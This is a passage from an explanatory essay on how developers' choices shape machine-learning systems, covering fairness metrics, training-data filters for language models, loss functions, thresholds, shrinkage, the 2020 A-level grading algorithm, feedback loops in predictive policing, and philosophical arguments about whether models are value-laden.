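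The study used two measures of fairness. Equal opportunity compares recall across groups, meaning the share of deserving people whom the model approves. Predictive parity compares precision, the share of approved people who deserve it. An applicant has more reason to care about recall, and a lender about precision. The table shows how often cleaning the data significantly widened or narrowed the gap between groups. In the remaining cases it made no clear difference.

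| What the software repaired | Recall gap worse | Recall gap better | Precision gap worse | Precision gap better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blanks | 37.0% | 14.8% | 22.2% | 30.6% |
| Unusual values | 48.7% | 3.7% | 23.8% | 14.8% |
| Suspected wrong labels | 4.8% | 81.0% | 47.6% | 33.3% |

Repairing unusual values did little good by any standard and reduced accuracy in nearly half the cases. For labels, where the table has only 21 comparisons per measure, correcting suspected errors usually narrowed the recall gap but widened the precision gap more often than it narrowed it. A developer can therefore call this repair fair by reporting only the recall gap, or unfair by reporting only the precision gap.

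The software flagged people whose labels looked implausible given the rest of their record, then reversed those labels. A record showing a well-paid person who left school at 14 might contain a typing mistake, or the person might have done well. Nobody had a verified clean copy of these data sets, so nobody knows which of the suspected errors were real. In 37 of 40 cases, Guha and colleagues found at least one repair that left fairness no worse. A developer who compares methods can therefore usually avoid making fairness worse by the chosen measure, but someone still has to choose that measure.

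### Cut-offs and categories

Adult, one of the data sets in that study, comes from a 1994 US survey and is used to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. More than 300 papers on fairness had used it before Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021) traced its source and recovered the actual incomes in *Retiring Adult*.

The median income in 1994 was $26,000. The $50,000 cut-off was at the 76th percentile for the whole population, but the 88th for Black people and the 89th for women. A program that answered "no" for every woman would have been right about 89 per cent of the time. A standard model was 92.7 per cent accurate for women and 91.4 per cent for Black people, compared with 85 per cent overall. Its accuracy was higher for these groups mostly because so few of their members earned more than $50,000, so the higher figures don't show that the model served them especially well.

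Ding and colleagues varied the income cut-off from $6,000 to $70,000 and tested three well-known methods for making predictions fairer. Forcing the model to select both groups at equal rates reduced accuracy much more near $25,000 than near $50,000. With one method, the gap in recall also grew steadily as the cut-off rose. Hundreds of papers had tested their methods at $50,000, where fairness seemed to require an unusually small loss of accuracy.

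"Retiring Adult" tests a range of income cut-offs, so its findings do not depend on one arbitrary number. Such tests do not show where an agency should set the cut-off for a real benefit, because that depends on whom the benefit is for. The paper's replacement for the Adult data set keeps $50,000 as the default so that researchers can swap one data set for the other, but it also offers other cut-offs.

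Merging categories can also hide differences between groups. Suppose a lender approves 60 per cent of White applicants, 70 per cent of 300 applicants from a second group and 30 per cent of 100 from a third. If an analyst merges the last two groups as "non-White", their combined approval rate is (210 + 30) ÷ 400, or 60 per cent, and the report shows no disparity.

There is some evidence that the choice of groups changes findings. When Guha and colleagues compared White people with everyone else, and men with women, filling in missing values was more than twice as likely to widen the recall gap as to narrow it. When they combined characteristics, for example by comparing White men with Black women, it was slightly more likely to narrow the gap than to widen it (27.8 against 22.2 per cent). This comparison does not isolate the effect of merging groups, because the second analysis covered fewer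 data sets and left out people who were disadvantaged in only one respect.

US courts faced the same question in lawsuits by Black women who could not prove sex discrimination because their employers had not mistreated White women. Mitchell and colleagues recall these cases, which the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw analysed. An analyst with enough data can report results for finer groups, so that large differences between them are not hidden. But the groups soon become too small for reliable estimates, and someone has to decide which of them matter.

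### When the past stops counting

Someone also has to decide how far back the records should go. Mitchell and colleagues see limits on how long bankruptcies and missed court dates count as decisions more about how a person ought to be judged than about accurate measurement.

An example shows what such a rule does to a prediction. Take 4,000 defendants who are alike except that 1,000 of them missed a court date many years ago. Of those 1,000, 16 per cent will miss their next date, compared with 12 per cent of the others. If a time limit deletes the old absences, the model can no longer tell the two groups apart, and the best it can do is predict the average for all of them:

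(160 + 360) ÷ 4,000 = 13%

For people whose remaining details match, 13 per cent is exactly right, so the model has no statistical bias relative to the shortened record. Relative to the full record, its prediction is 3 points too low for people with an old absence and 1 point too high for everyone else. Leaving out old absences therefore lowers the prediction for people who have them and slightly raises it for people who never missed a date.

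A developer can check whether old missed court dates still predict anything. If they do not, deleting them loses no accuracy, and no one has reason to object. If they do, more data would give a better estimate of how much accuracy is lost by ignoring them, but would not show when a person has earned forgiveness. US credit reports, for example, drop a bankruptcy sooner if the debtor followed a repayment plan. Counting missed court dates forever also reflects a view about how to judge people, since it holds one missed at 19 against someone who is now 50.

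### Which pages a language model learns from

Developers of language models start with copies of billions of web pages, many of them spam, pornography or repeated boilerplate. No one can read them all, so developers use programs to decide which to keep.

Early filters were crude. The makers of C4, a collection of English web pages from April 2019, discarded every page that contained even one word from a list of obscene terms, which removed about 30 million of 395 million pages. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) found that the list removed 42 per cent of the pages in African American English and 32 per cent of those in English associated with Hispanic speakers, but only 6.2 per cent of those in English associated with White speakers. The list also disproportionately removed text about gay, lesbian and transgender people. Some of these removals were plain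 errors, because a word list can't distinguish a health leaflet from a piece of abuse. Whether a page with swearing belongs in the collection, however, depends on taste and purpose.

For its 2020 model GPT-3, OpenAI trained a filter to recognize pages that resembled Wikipedia, books, and articles popular on Reddit. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt this filter and ran it on 910,000 articles from 1,410 US high school newspapers. Articles from larger schools and from richer, better-educated and more urban areas tended to score higher. Other things being equal, opinion pieces about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 percentage points above those about food, and using "I" or "you" lowered the score by 5 points. The filter's scores did not match ratings of news sites' factual accuracy or the award of literary prizes. The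 schools were not a random sample, since all used the same website template. Gururangan and colleagues conclude that no collection of text suits every purpose.

Newer filters often select "educational" pages. A large language model rates a sample of pages from 0 to 5, a small model learns to imitate the ratings, and developers keep the pages it scores above a threshold, commonly 3. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) told another model to rewrite 100,000 pages in the style of Wikipedia without changing the information. Average scores rose on all three filters tested, from 1.19 to 1.49 on the most stable one. Depending on the filter, between 5 and 7 per cent of the pages rose from a score of 2 or lower to a passing score. These figures are approximate because the rewriting may have altered some content, but a filter for educational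 value should not depend so much on style.

Engineers can try to fix that defect, and they have fixed similar ones. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) found that one filter gave higher scores to shorter texts. The effect disappeared when the researchers matched the lengths of the low-quality examples to those of the good ones. The rebuilt GPT-3 filter favored longer articles, adding 9 points each time the length doubled, though nobody considered length a measure of quality in either case.

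Even a filter with no such defects would need a definition of quality. *Building High-Quality Datasets for Portuguese LLMs* (2025) calls the concept "inherently ambiguous without further specification" and instead describes separate filters for educational, scientific and offensive text. Other developers define quality by results. According to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), the developers of DCLM, a widely used collection, chose their filter because models trained on the text it selected scored higher on general tests such as MMLU, a set of exam questions. *Gaperon* (2025) reports that this filter ranks every sampled MMLU question among the top 5 per cent of web text. If developers keep only that 5 per cent, any exam questions that have leaked onto the web become about 20 times as common in the training data. In practice, "quality" here means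 text that helps a model with exams, which is a more suitable aim for a tutor than for a model that has to follow a family argument.

In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) searched 12 open text collections for African American Language, providing the best recent evidence on whose language survives data preparation. A classifier found it in about 0.03 per cent of the documents in FineWeb, a large general collection, and in 0.0009 per cent of those in FineWeb-Edu, the educational version, about a thirtieth of the share. Thirteen of 16 filters were more likely to remove texts that the classifier assigned to this dialect than texts in mainstream White English.

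The classifier is a weak point. When native speakers checked pages from C4 that it had labelled as the dialect with over 90 per cent confidence, they found features of the dialect in only 23 per cent. Many of the rest were lists of search terms and musicians' names. The test of filters used texts that the classifier had labelled with at least 80 per cent confidence, so some filters may have been rejecting junk rather than dialect. In a second test, on texts from known sources, most filters were more likely to keep transcripts of real conversation than tweets or rap lyrics. Such transcripts are scarce online, and Deas and colleagues suspect that the choice of sources matters more than the filters. Companies keep the collections behind their leading models private, so nobody outside those companies can run the same check on them.

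Better classifiers would make these counts more accurate, but they would not show how much of the dialect a collection should contain, and what kind. The three native speakers judged 28.9 per cent of such texts in the filtered C4 inappropriate for a model to produce, but they hardly agreed on which ones. Deas and colleagues also cite a study in which African American users preferred chatbots that reply in mainstream English. A developer could reasonably want a model to understand the dialect without imitating it, and would then need to keep texts that a filter for suitable model output would remove.

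## How do training and retraining reinforce those choices?

Once the training data are ready, a developer still has to choose a loss function, a formula that turns each gap between a prediction and a recorded answer into a penalty. Training then searches for the model with the smallest total penalty, so different loss functions can produce different models from the same data.

### Three predictions from five patients

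Suppose five patients have identical files. Four stayed in hospital for one day and the fifth stayed for six, and a model has to give one prediction, c, for everyone with that file. If the penalty is the squared error, the total is:

4 × (c − 1)² + (c − 6)²

This is smallest at c = 2, the mean. If the penalty is the absolute error, meaning the size of the gap without squaring, the total for any c between 1 and 6 is:

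4 × (c − 1) + (6 − c) = 3c + 2

This grows with c, so the best prediction is 1, the median. If the hospital weights each day of underestimation five times as heavily as each day of overestimation, the total becomes 4 × (c − 1) + 5 × (6 − c) = 26 − c. This falls as c rises, so the best prediction is 6.

A manager who orders meals for many such patients wants a prediction of 2 days, because five patients stayed ten days in total, an average of two each. A patient who asks how long people usually stay wants 1, and staff on a ward that cannot risk running out of beds may want 6. Each prediction is right for the target that its penalty implies.

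*Direction Augmentation in the Evaluation of Armed Conflict Predictions* (2023) calls it incoherent to score mean forecasts by absolute error, since a forecaster who knew that rule would have reported medians. According to *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (2009), anyone who asks for a forecast should therefore specify in advance either the penalty for errors or the quantity they want.

The choice of error measure also matters for the forum post that 42 per cent of raters call toxic. Even if the developer trains on every rater's verdict, a model trained to minimise absolute error predicts 0, the same answer as a majority vote.

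### When is a probability high enough to act on?

Many models estimate a probability, and somebody has to choose the level at which to act on it. Let p be the probability that a patient has cancer, C_FP the cost of a false alarm and C_FN the cost of a miss. If correct decisions cost nothing, treating the patient has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FP, and sending the patient home has an expected cost of p × C_FN. Treatment is the cheaper choice when:

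(1 − p) × C_FP < p × C_FN

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. If a miss is five times as bad, it is 1/6, or about 0.17. Ling and Sheng (2008), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem*, point out that traditional programs use a fixed threshold of 0.5, which treats both errors as equally bad. A developer who keeps that threshold makes this judgment even without thinking about it. *Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning*, part of the documentation for the popular software library scikit-learn, calls the 0.5 default "most likely not optimal".

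The right threshold can differ from case to case. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, illustrates this with figures for credit card purchases. Refusing a fraudulent purchase gains the bank $20, and refusing an honest one loses it $20 by annoying the customer. Approving a fraudulent purchase loses the full amount, and approving an honest one earns 2 per cent of it. With these figures, the bank should refuse a $1,000 purchase if the chance of fraud is above about 4 per cent, but a $50 purchase only if it is above about 23 per cent. Most of the customers it refuses near either threshold are honest.

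A well-known German credit dataset comes with a cost table in which lending to a defaulter costs 5 and refusing a good customer costs 1. A bank that followed it would refuse anyone with more than a 17 per cent chance of default. Elkan found an accounting mistake in the table. A refusal leaves the bank with the same money whether or not the applicant would have repaid, so both kinds of refusal should have the same entry. The mistake does not change the threshold, which depends only on the difference between the entries for refusing and lending for each kind of applicant, but a bank that used the table to add up its profits would get the wrong total.

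The table counts only the bank's costs, which matters more for applicants. Adding 4 for what a good customer loses by being refused would make both errors cost 5 and raise the threshold to 0.5. Adding the harm that a default does to the borrower would lower it again. Repayment records, however many there are, cannot determine whose losses belong in the table.

A threshold can also work against people the bank knows little about. Hellström and colleagues describe a system that classifies an application as "approve" but rejects it anyway because the model's confidence is too low. Predictions are usually less certain for groups with few records, so this rule may reject more of their members even if they repay as reliably as anyone else.

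### Small groups and the overall average

Statisticians often deal with small groups by shrinkage, which moves each group's estimate towards the overall average. Suppose a college wants to know what share of the students from each school will finish a course. Write n for the number of past students from a school and k for the weight given to the overall average, expressed as a number of people:

estimate = (n × school's observed rate + k × overall rate) / (n + k)

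Suppose 40 per cent of all students finish, and the college sets k at 80. Students from one school finish at a true rate of 60 per cent, but the college has seen only 20 of them. The expected estimate is (20 × 60 + 80 × 40) ÷ 100 = 44 per cent, a bias of −16 points. If the college had seen 2,000, the bias would be less than 1 point.

In many cases this deliberate bias makes the estimate better. The table gives the typical error (the square root of the mean squared error) with and without shrinkage, in percentage points:

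| True rate at the school | Past students | Bias from shrinkage | Typical error with shrinkage | Typical error without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20 | −8 | 8.3 | 11.2 |
| 60% | 20 | −16 | 16.1 | 11.0 |
| 60% | 2,000 | −0.8 | 1.3 | 1.1 |

For an above-average school with 20 past students, shrinkage reduces the error unless the true completion rate is above about 54 per cent. If most small schools are close to the average, shrinkage makes the college's errors smaller overall, but the largest biases fall on the small schools furthest from the average. A small school where only 20 per cent finish benefits from shrinkage, because the college overestimates its students' chances of finishing.

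A college that minimizes its total error accepts this distribution of mistakes, even if no one discussed it. In *Fuck the Algorithm*, Stinson (2022) similarly objects to maximizing average accuracy because it tends to favour whatever works for the majority. Stinson gives the example of a method that sorts data into a fixed number of clusters by minimizing the total distance to the cluster centres. If the data contain a large, spread-out group and a small, distant one, a method with two centres can place both inside the large group. A small change to the formula gives each group its own centre.

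### The A-level grades of 2020

A rule for small groups affected hundreds of thousands of school leavers in England in 2020. The government had cancelled A-levels, the exams that most university places depend on, because of the pandemic. Schools sent in a grade for each student and ranked the students in each subject. Ofqual, the exam regulator, found these grades too generous. They would have raised the share of A*, the top grade, from 7.7 to 13.9 per cent in a year. Almost all the teachers Ofqual interviewed had predicted how students would do on a good day.

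The method that Ofqual chose instead is set out in Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020). For each school and subject, it worked as follows:

1. Take the spread of grades that the school's students achieved in recent years.
2. Adjust it if this year's students had better or worse results in earlier exams than their predecessors.
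3. Hand out those grades in the order of the teachers' ranking.

In Ofqual's worked example, a class of 35 receives three A* grades, five As, nine Bs and so on. The student ranked last fails because 4 of the school's 89 previous students had failed.

Under Ofqual's formula, a brilliant student at a school that had never had an A* had little chance of getting one. Stinson objects that it was impossible, but the formula did allow it if the new students' earlier results were good enough. However, the adjustment in Ofqual's example adds only 1.2 percentage points at A*, which is less than half a student in a class of 35.

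Past results are a poor guide for very small classes, so Ofqual measured the size of each class by a formula that stays low if either number of entries is low:

size = 1 / (0.5 ÷ entries this year + 0.5 ÷ entries in past years)

Students kept their teachers' grades if the subject's size was below 5 and received the statistical model's grades if it was above 15. Between those sizes, Ofqual blended the two. For example, a subject with 6 entries this year and 12 in past years has a size of 8, which gives the teachers' grades a weight of 70 per cent.

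Ofqual also considered a shrinkage formula in which the teachers' grades counted as much as 6 students, but rejected it because generous grades would have kept a noticeable influence even in fairly large classes. To choose the cut-offs, it simulated the effect of marking 30 per cent of students one grade too high. The share of A grades or better rose by 0.43 percentage points with cut-offs of 1 and 10, by 0.89 with 5 and 15, and by 1.51 with 10 and 20. Higher cut-offs would have protected more students from unreliable statistics, but also exempted more of them from the correction for generous marking.

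Ofqual defended the exemption on the ground that no statistical model can reliably predict grades for very small groups. But small classes are not equally common everywhere. This table draws on Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020); the last three columns show the share of entries with an A or A*:

| School or college | Entries in exempt classes | Entries marked down | 2019 exams | Calculated grades | Final grades |
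|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent (fee-paying) | 8.3% | 33.8% | 43.3% | 48.7% | 60.4% |
| Free schools (state-funded) | 17.3% | 38.9% | 26.2% | 29.0% | 39.8% |
| Comprehensive and middle | 5.4% | 41.2% | 19.5% | 22.1% | 32.7% |
| Further education | 5.9% | 45.6% | 12.3% | 13.7% | 23.9% |
| Sixth-form colleges | 0.6% | 39.8% | 21.9% | 22.0% | 31.5% |

Under the calculated grades, independent schools gained 5.4 points and sixth-form colleges 0.2. Ofqual attributes such differences mainly to small classes. The exemption for small classes probably helped independent schools, but these figures do not isolate its effect. Excluding the fully exempt classes lowers the independent schools' share only from 48.7 to 47.7 per cent, so most of their gain must come from partly exempt classes or something else. Free schools had twice as many entries in exempt classes as independent schools but gained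 only 2.8 points. Relative to their 2019 results, comprehensives gained at least as much as independent schools.

Stinson writes that private school students were more likely to see their grades rise above their teachers' assessments. The official figures do not support this. The model raised the grades for 1.6 per cent of independent schools' entries, compared with 2.2 per cent nationally. Independent schools had an advantage because the model lowered the grades for a smaller share of their entries.

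Students protested using the slogan quoted in Stinson's title, and on 17 August Ofqual announced that everyone would receive the higher of the two grades. The change did not remove the gap between types of school. Independent schools led comprehensives by 23.8 percentage points at A or above in 2019, by 26.6 under the calculated grades and by 27.7 under the final ones. At C or above, however, comprehensives gained more, partly because most independent school students were already reaching that grade. A later official study, *An evaluation of centre assessment grades from summer 2020*, found that teachers' grades had risen slightly more at independent schools, but that students in the most deprived areas had closed some of the gap with other students.

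Ofqual reported no evidence that either set of grades was systematically biased against students from disadvantaged backgrounds. Many students had a different objection, which Ofqual's test for bias does not measure. They wanted a grade for their own work, but the model estimated what a class like theirs would have achieved.

### Models that exaggerate their data

A model can also make a pattern stronger than it was in the training data, which researchers call bias amplification. In *Men Also Like Shopping*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017) trained a model to describe what people were doing in photographs. Men were the cooks in 33 per cent of the training pictures of cooking, but in only 16 per cent of the model's descriptions of new cooking pictures.

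Training a model for accuracy can be enough to make it exaggerate an imbalance in its data. If a picture does not show clearly who is cooking, and two-thirds of cooks are women, "woman" is the best guess every time. A model that recognized the cook in half of the pictures and guessed "woman" in the rest would name a man in 16.5 per cent of all the pictures. It could keep the original proportions by guessing "man" at random in a third of the unclear pictures, but its accuracy on those pictures would fall from 67 per cent to about 56.

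Zhao and colleagues corrected the predictions as a batch, aiming to bring the share of men in each activity within 5 percentage points of its share in the training data. Their method chooses the changes that lower the model's scores least, so it lost almost no accuracy. It reduced the average amplification across activities by 40.5 per cent, though the predicted share of men among cooks rose only to 20 per cent.

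In *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification* (2022), Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues created an artificial bias to find out when amplification occurs. They sorted pictures of objects into two classes, then inverted many more pictures in one class than in the other (80 and 20 per cent in one experiment). Inversion was therefore a useful but imperfect clue to a picture's class.

The models relied most heavily on whether a picture was inverted early in training, because inversion is easier to recognize than an object. Bias amplification fell as they learned about the objects. When Hall and colleagues swapped the roles, making the class easier to recognize than the group, the models at first weakened the bias. Very small and very large models amplified the bias more than mid-sized ones. The setting that gave the best accuracy was not the one that amplified bias least, so a developer who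 tunes only for accuracy may unknowingly choose more amplification.

These experiments used image classifiers with two classes, and Hall and colleagues say that language models need separate study. They also warn that a model that doesn't amplify bias can still be biased, since it reproduces whatever bias is in the data.

Shrinking a trained model can increase its errors more for some groups than for others. In *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models*, Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues (2020) trained networks to recognize blond hair in photographs of celebrities. They then pruned the networks, deleting most of their numerical weights so that they could run on small devices. Removing 95 per cent of the weights lowered accuracy only from 94.7 to 93.4 per cent, but the rate at which the model wrongly called men blond rose by 49.5 per cent, compared with 6.3 per cent for everyone else. Blond men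 made up only 0.85 per cent of the training pictures. Hooker and colleagues conclude that pruning preserves overall performance by doing worse on rare cases.

Their other figures make the comparison between the sexes less one-sided:

| Error | Men, full model | Men, pruned | Others, full model | Others, pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongly called blond | 0.9% | 1.4% | 4.1% | 4.4% |
| Blond hair missed | 62.7% | 67.9% | 19.1% | 26.8% |
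| All errors | 2.4% | 3.0% | 7.2% | 8.9% |

Misses rose more for the others than for men, and total errors rose by about a quarter in both groups. The difference by age is more consistent, with total errors rising by 36 per cent for older people and 21 per cent for young ones. *Bias in Pruned Vision Models* (2023) reports that networks may show no added bias with up to 90 per cent of their weights removed, if developers prune them suitably and then train them further.

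### Patrols that find crime where they go

Many organizations retrain their models on new records, and the models' earlier decisions affect what those records contain. Predictive policing programs, for example, use records of past incidents to decide where to send patrols, and the patrols then record new incidents in the places they visit.

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models this with an urn of red and black balls, which stand for recorded crimes in areas A and B. Each morning an officer draws a ball, puts it back and patrols the matching area. If the officer finds a crime there, another ball of the same colour goes into the urn.

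If both areas have the same crime rate, the share of red balls settles at a random level, and the starting number of balls of each colour determines how likely each level is. If there is one of each at the start, every share from 0 to 100 per cent is equally likely. The police may therefore end up patrolling one area nine times as often as the other, with records that appear to justify the difference.

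If the rates differ even slightly, the gap in patrols keeps growing. Suppose a patrol finds a crime on 10 per cent of its visits to A and 11 per cent of its visits to B. If patrols were allocated in proportion to crime, they would spend about 52 per cent of their time in B. But in the urn, B gains balls a little faster, which brings more patrols and so more balls, until B receives practically every patrol.

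Ensign and colleagues count this as a failure because they want each area to receive police in proportion to its crime. A chief who wanted only to find the most crimes might be content, since an officer who always went to B would find 11 crimes in 100 days instead of about 10.5. But the records would then contain nothing new about A, so the chief would not notice if crime there doubled.

Reports from residents weaken the loop because they arrive whether or not a patrol is nearby. If reports match the true crime rates and count as much as discoveries, the formula of Ensign and colleagues assigns 46.4 per cent of patrols to A in this example, instead of the correct 47.6. The distortion grows when the areas' crime rates differ more. With rates of 10 and 20 per cent, A would get 26.8 per cent of patrols instead of 33.3.

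Their correction is to discard more of the records from places that the police visit more often. Suppose both areas have a crime rate of 10 per cent, but patrols go to A on 900 days out of 1,000:

| | Area A | Area B |
|---|---|---|
| Days of patrol | 900 | 100 |
| Crimes found | 90 | 10 |
| Share of records discarded | 90% | 10% |
| Records kept | 9 | 9 |

The remaining records show the areas as equal. This works only if patrols are equally good at finding crime everywhere, which is not true of the police in North and South.

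An earlier simulation by Kristian Lum and William Isaac (2016) used PredPol, a commercial program that the Los Angeles police and others have used. PredPol treats crimes like earthquakes, so each recorded incident raises the predicted rate nearby, and the effect fades with time. As Ensign and colleagues describe it, Lum and Isaac combined police records from Oakland, California, with an estimate of where drug users lived, based on public health data. When patrols added the crimes they discovered to the records, the program kept sending patrols back to the same neighbourhoods, and its predictions moved far from the estimated rates of drug use.

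Ensign and colleagues used the same data to compare the Oakland area with the most recorded incidents (609) to a randomly chosen area with 7. Estimated drug use was much closer, at 3.69 and 2.36 incidents a day, so the first area should have received 61 per cent of patrols. Their urn model sent every patrol there. PredPol's predictions varied wildly from one run to the next. With the correction, they stayed around the right share but were still noisy.

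Both studies simulated what patrols would find, so they show that such a loop can happen, not that it happened in Oakland. Some evidence of loops comes from search engines and recommendation systems in actual use. Stinson describes a "winner-take-all" effect, in which users click on the top results and the clicks keep those results at the top. Stinson also cites a 2019 study which found that the most cited 5 per cent of papers had received a growing share of citations since Google Scholar launched. That fits a feedback loop, but academic publishing changed in other ways over the same years.

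In lending, a feedback loop can also keep a group from getting loans. If a bank refuses applicants because it has too few records to be confident about people like them, it gets no repayment records from them. Its next model will be just as uncertain, however reliably those people would repay.

### Models that learn from other models

If developers train a new model on an old one's output, a loop can form without any decisions about people. Hellström and colleagues call this inherited bias. In their example, a program that detects smiles less well at some ages supplies training data for another, which learns the same error. Developers of language models do something similar when they use one model's ratings to train the filters that select the next model's training text.

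The cooking pictures show how such errors could build up. Suppose again that a model correctly identifies the cook's gender in half of the pictures and guesses "woman" in the rest, which halves the share of men. If each new model were trained only on the previous model's labels, then even with no change in who actually cooks, the labeled share of men would fall from 33 per cent to about 16, then 8, then 4.

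Rare material can also disappear by chance. If 1 per cent of a model's texts are in a certain dialect, a random sample of 100 has a 37 per cent chance of containing none. A new model trained only on a sample with none could not learn the dialect.

Developers can limit the damage by keeping the original data. If each new training set were half original pictures with their human labels and half pictures labelled by the latest model, the share of men would stop falling at 22 per cent in the training data and 11 per cent in the model's predictions.

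## Does the need for assumptions make every model value-laden?

The developers in the cases so far could have chosen differently. A hospital can predict illness instead of cost, and a bank can move its threshold. Some philosophers make a stronger claim: that nobody, however careful, could build a useful model without relying on social or moral values. Gabbrielle Johnson, in *Are Algorithms Value-Free?* (2024), defends it by applying older arguments about science to machine learning. The reasoning runs roughly as follows:

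1. A model makes predictions about cases it has not seen, and its data fit many different predictions.
2. Somebody therefore has to add assumptions that favour some predictions over others.
3. Nobody can fully justify a choice of assumptions without appealing to social or moral values.
4. Somebody also has to decide how much evidence is enough to act on, which depends on how bad a mistake would be.
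5. Social and moral values are therefore part of how any such model works.

Johnson asks only whether values enter in the step from data to conclusion. She sets aside the choice of project and the data, where nearly everyone agrees that they do, as well as imaginary programs that run on invented numbers and affect nobody. Hardly anyone disputes underdetermination or the need for assumptions, so the argument depends on whether the assumptions and the standard of evidence bring in values of this kind.

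### What the no-free-lunch theorem averages over

The no-free-lunch theorems, which Wolpert and Schaffer published in the 1990s, are a mathematical version of underdetermination. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, explain them with oatmeal. On each of three mornings, someone guesses whether the day's bowl will be tasty (T) or not (N), knowing only how the earlier bowls turned out. There are eight possible histories. This table counts the wrong guesses made by two rules, both of which start by guessing T:

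| History | "Same as yesterday" | "Opposite of yesterday" |
|---|---|---|
| TTT | 0 | 2 |
| TTN | 1 | 1 |
| TNT | 2 | 0 |
| TNN | 1 | 1 |
| NTT | 2 | 2 |
| NTN | 3 | 1 |
| NNT | 2 | 2 |
| NNN | 1 | 3 |
| Total | 12 | 12 |

All 128 possible rules, including these two, are wrong in 12 of 24 guesses. Each rule gets every guess right in one history, makes one mistake in three, makes two mistakes in another three, and gets every guess wrong in one.

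This average gives every history the same weight, which amounts to assuming that nobody can learn anything. After two tasty bowls, TTT and TTN are equally likely, so the first two bowls don't help predict the third. If each bowl instead has a 90 per cent chance of matching the previous day's, "same as yesterday" is wrong 23 per cent of the time on average, and "opposite of yesterday" is wrong 77 per cent of the time.

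The theorem therefore does not show that all learning methods are equally good in the real world. The original version also covers only cases outside the training data and counts each prediction as right or wrong, and it can fail for other penalties. A weaker result, which does not need the equal weights, is that for every learning program there is some possible situation in which it will probably do badly, so no program can work everywhere on data alone.

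In 2021, Dotan used the theorem to argue that choosing between rules requires values. On her account, accuracy gives no basis for the choice without assumptions, and any other virtue, such as simplicity, would need a justification that does not depend on accuracy. Social values are then natural candidates. In *Values in Machine Learning*, revised in December 2025, Sterkenburg objects that this conclusion is hasty, because developers can base their assumptions on what they believe about the problem. For example, whether one day's oatmeal resembles the last is a factual question about a kitchen, and a commitment to equality does not help answer it. Sterkenburg adds that if Hume was right that nothing ultimately justifies reasoning from past to future, moral values cannot justify it either.

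### Can simplicity be a social value?

Defenders of value-free science accept that scientists need assumptions, but want scientists to rely only on "epistemic" values, meaning those that serve the search for truth. They usually start from Thomas Kuhn's 1977 list: accuracy, consistency, breadth of scope, simplicity and fruitfulness.

In the 1990s, the philosopher Helen Longino drew on feminist work on science to propose an alternative to Kuhn's list of virtues. Her list includes novelty, whereas Kuhn wanted new theories to agree with accepted ones. If accepted theories have overlooked women, preferring theories that agree with them preserves the oversight. Someone has to choose between agreement and novelty, and their choice will depend partly on whether they are content with how things are.

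Johnson finds two arguments here. In the first, social values enter because they justify the choice between virtues. In the second, a virtue that looks neutral takes on social content from the setting in which people use it. Her example is the sleeping pill Ambien, which US regulators approved in 1992 with the same recommended dose for men and women. The trials had not accounted for average differences in metabolism between them. Twenty years later, researchers found that doctors were prescribing women nearly twice as much as they should, which left many women unfit to drive the next morning. Johnson attributes the mistake to a preference for simplicity that made the male body the standard case.

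The example shows that the errors from a simplification can fall on the people it leaves out, as they can when a college shrinks small schools' results towards the average. It gives weaker support to the claim that simplicity is itself a social value. The assumption that one dose suited everyone was false, and a researcher who cared only about accurate doses would have had good reason to test it. Social values more plausibly affected the earlier decision about whose bodies to study.

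Johnson points to the choice in machine learning between a simple model with a fixed form and a more flexible one. Developers often justify that choice by the model's purpose, which is partly a social matter. But a purpose can determine which errors matter without determining which model makes fewer of them, and people who disagree about the purpose can still agree about the test results.

### How much evidence is enough?

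Richard Rudner made the argument from inductive risk in 1953. He argued that evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has to judge that the evidence is strong enough, and that judgment depends on how serious a mistake would be. In Johnson's version of Rudner's example, a manufacturer needs more confidence in a batch of seat belt buckles than in a batch of trouser belt buckles. The argument does not depend on any link between simplicity and politics. Heather Douglas revived it in 2000 and later stressed that scientists' authority obliges them to consider the consequences if others act on their mistakes.

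Johnson applies this to a program that recognizes human shapes. Accuracy of 75 per cent would be tolerable for switching on office lights, but not for stopping a self-driving car. The same point follows from the threshold formula for acting on a probability.

In 1956, Richard Jeffrey considered whether scientists could avoid value judgments by reporting probabilities and leaving the decisions to others. The makers of COMPAS, a commercial score that US judges use to assess the risk of reoffending, describe its role similarly. Their guide puts the score at the first of five steps and leaves interpretation and planning to officials.

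Rudner had anticipated this, writing that a scientist who reports a probability of 30 per cent has accepted the hypothesis that 30 per cent is right. Critics answer that stating a degree of confidence is not the same as accepting a hypothesis. Johnson grants this for the sake of argument, because most programs also classify people or make predictions that others act on. She also cites research in which risk scores swayed judges' rulings.

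Reporting probabilities lets the judge, rather than the developer, set the threshold, but the developer must still decide when the probabilities are good enough to release. A developer who sorts them into "low" and "high" risk is also still setting a threshold. The argument from inductive risk is hard to avoid for any model that people use to make decisions.

Biddle (2020), in *On Predicting Recidivism*, argues that developers of the same kind of tool cannot avoid trade-offs that reflect values. He finds such trade-offs at six stages: framing the problem, choosing data, balancing accuracy against explainability, choosing a conception of fairness, choosing the form of the output, and deciding how open to be about the system. He also examines *Wisconsin v. Loomis*, an influential court decision on the use of proprietary risk scores in sentencing. Framing and data fall outside Johnson's question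 about inference, so Biddle's list describes practice better than her account does, but it does less to show that inference itself requires values.

### COMPAS and two standards of fairness

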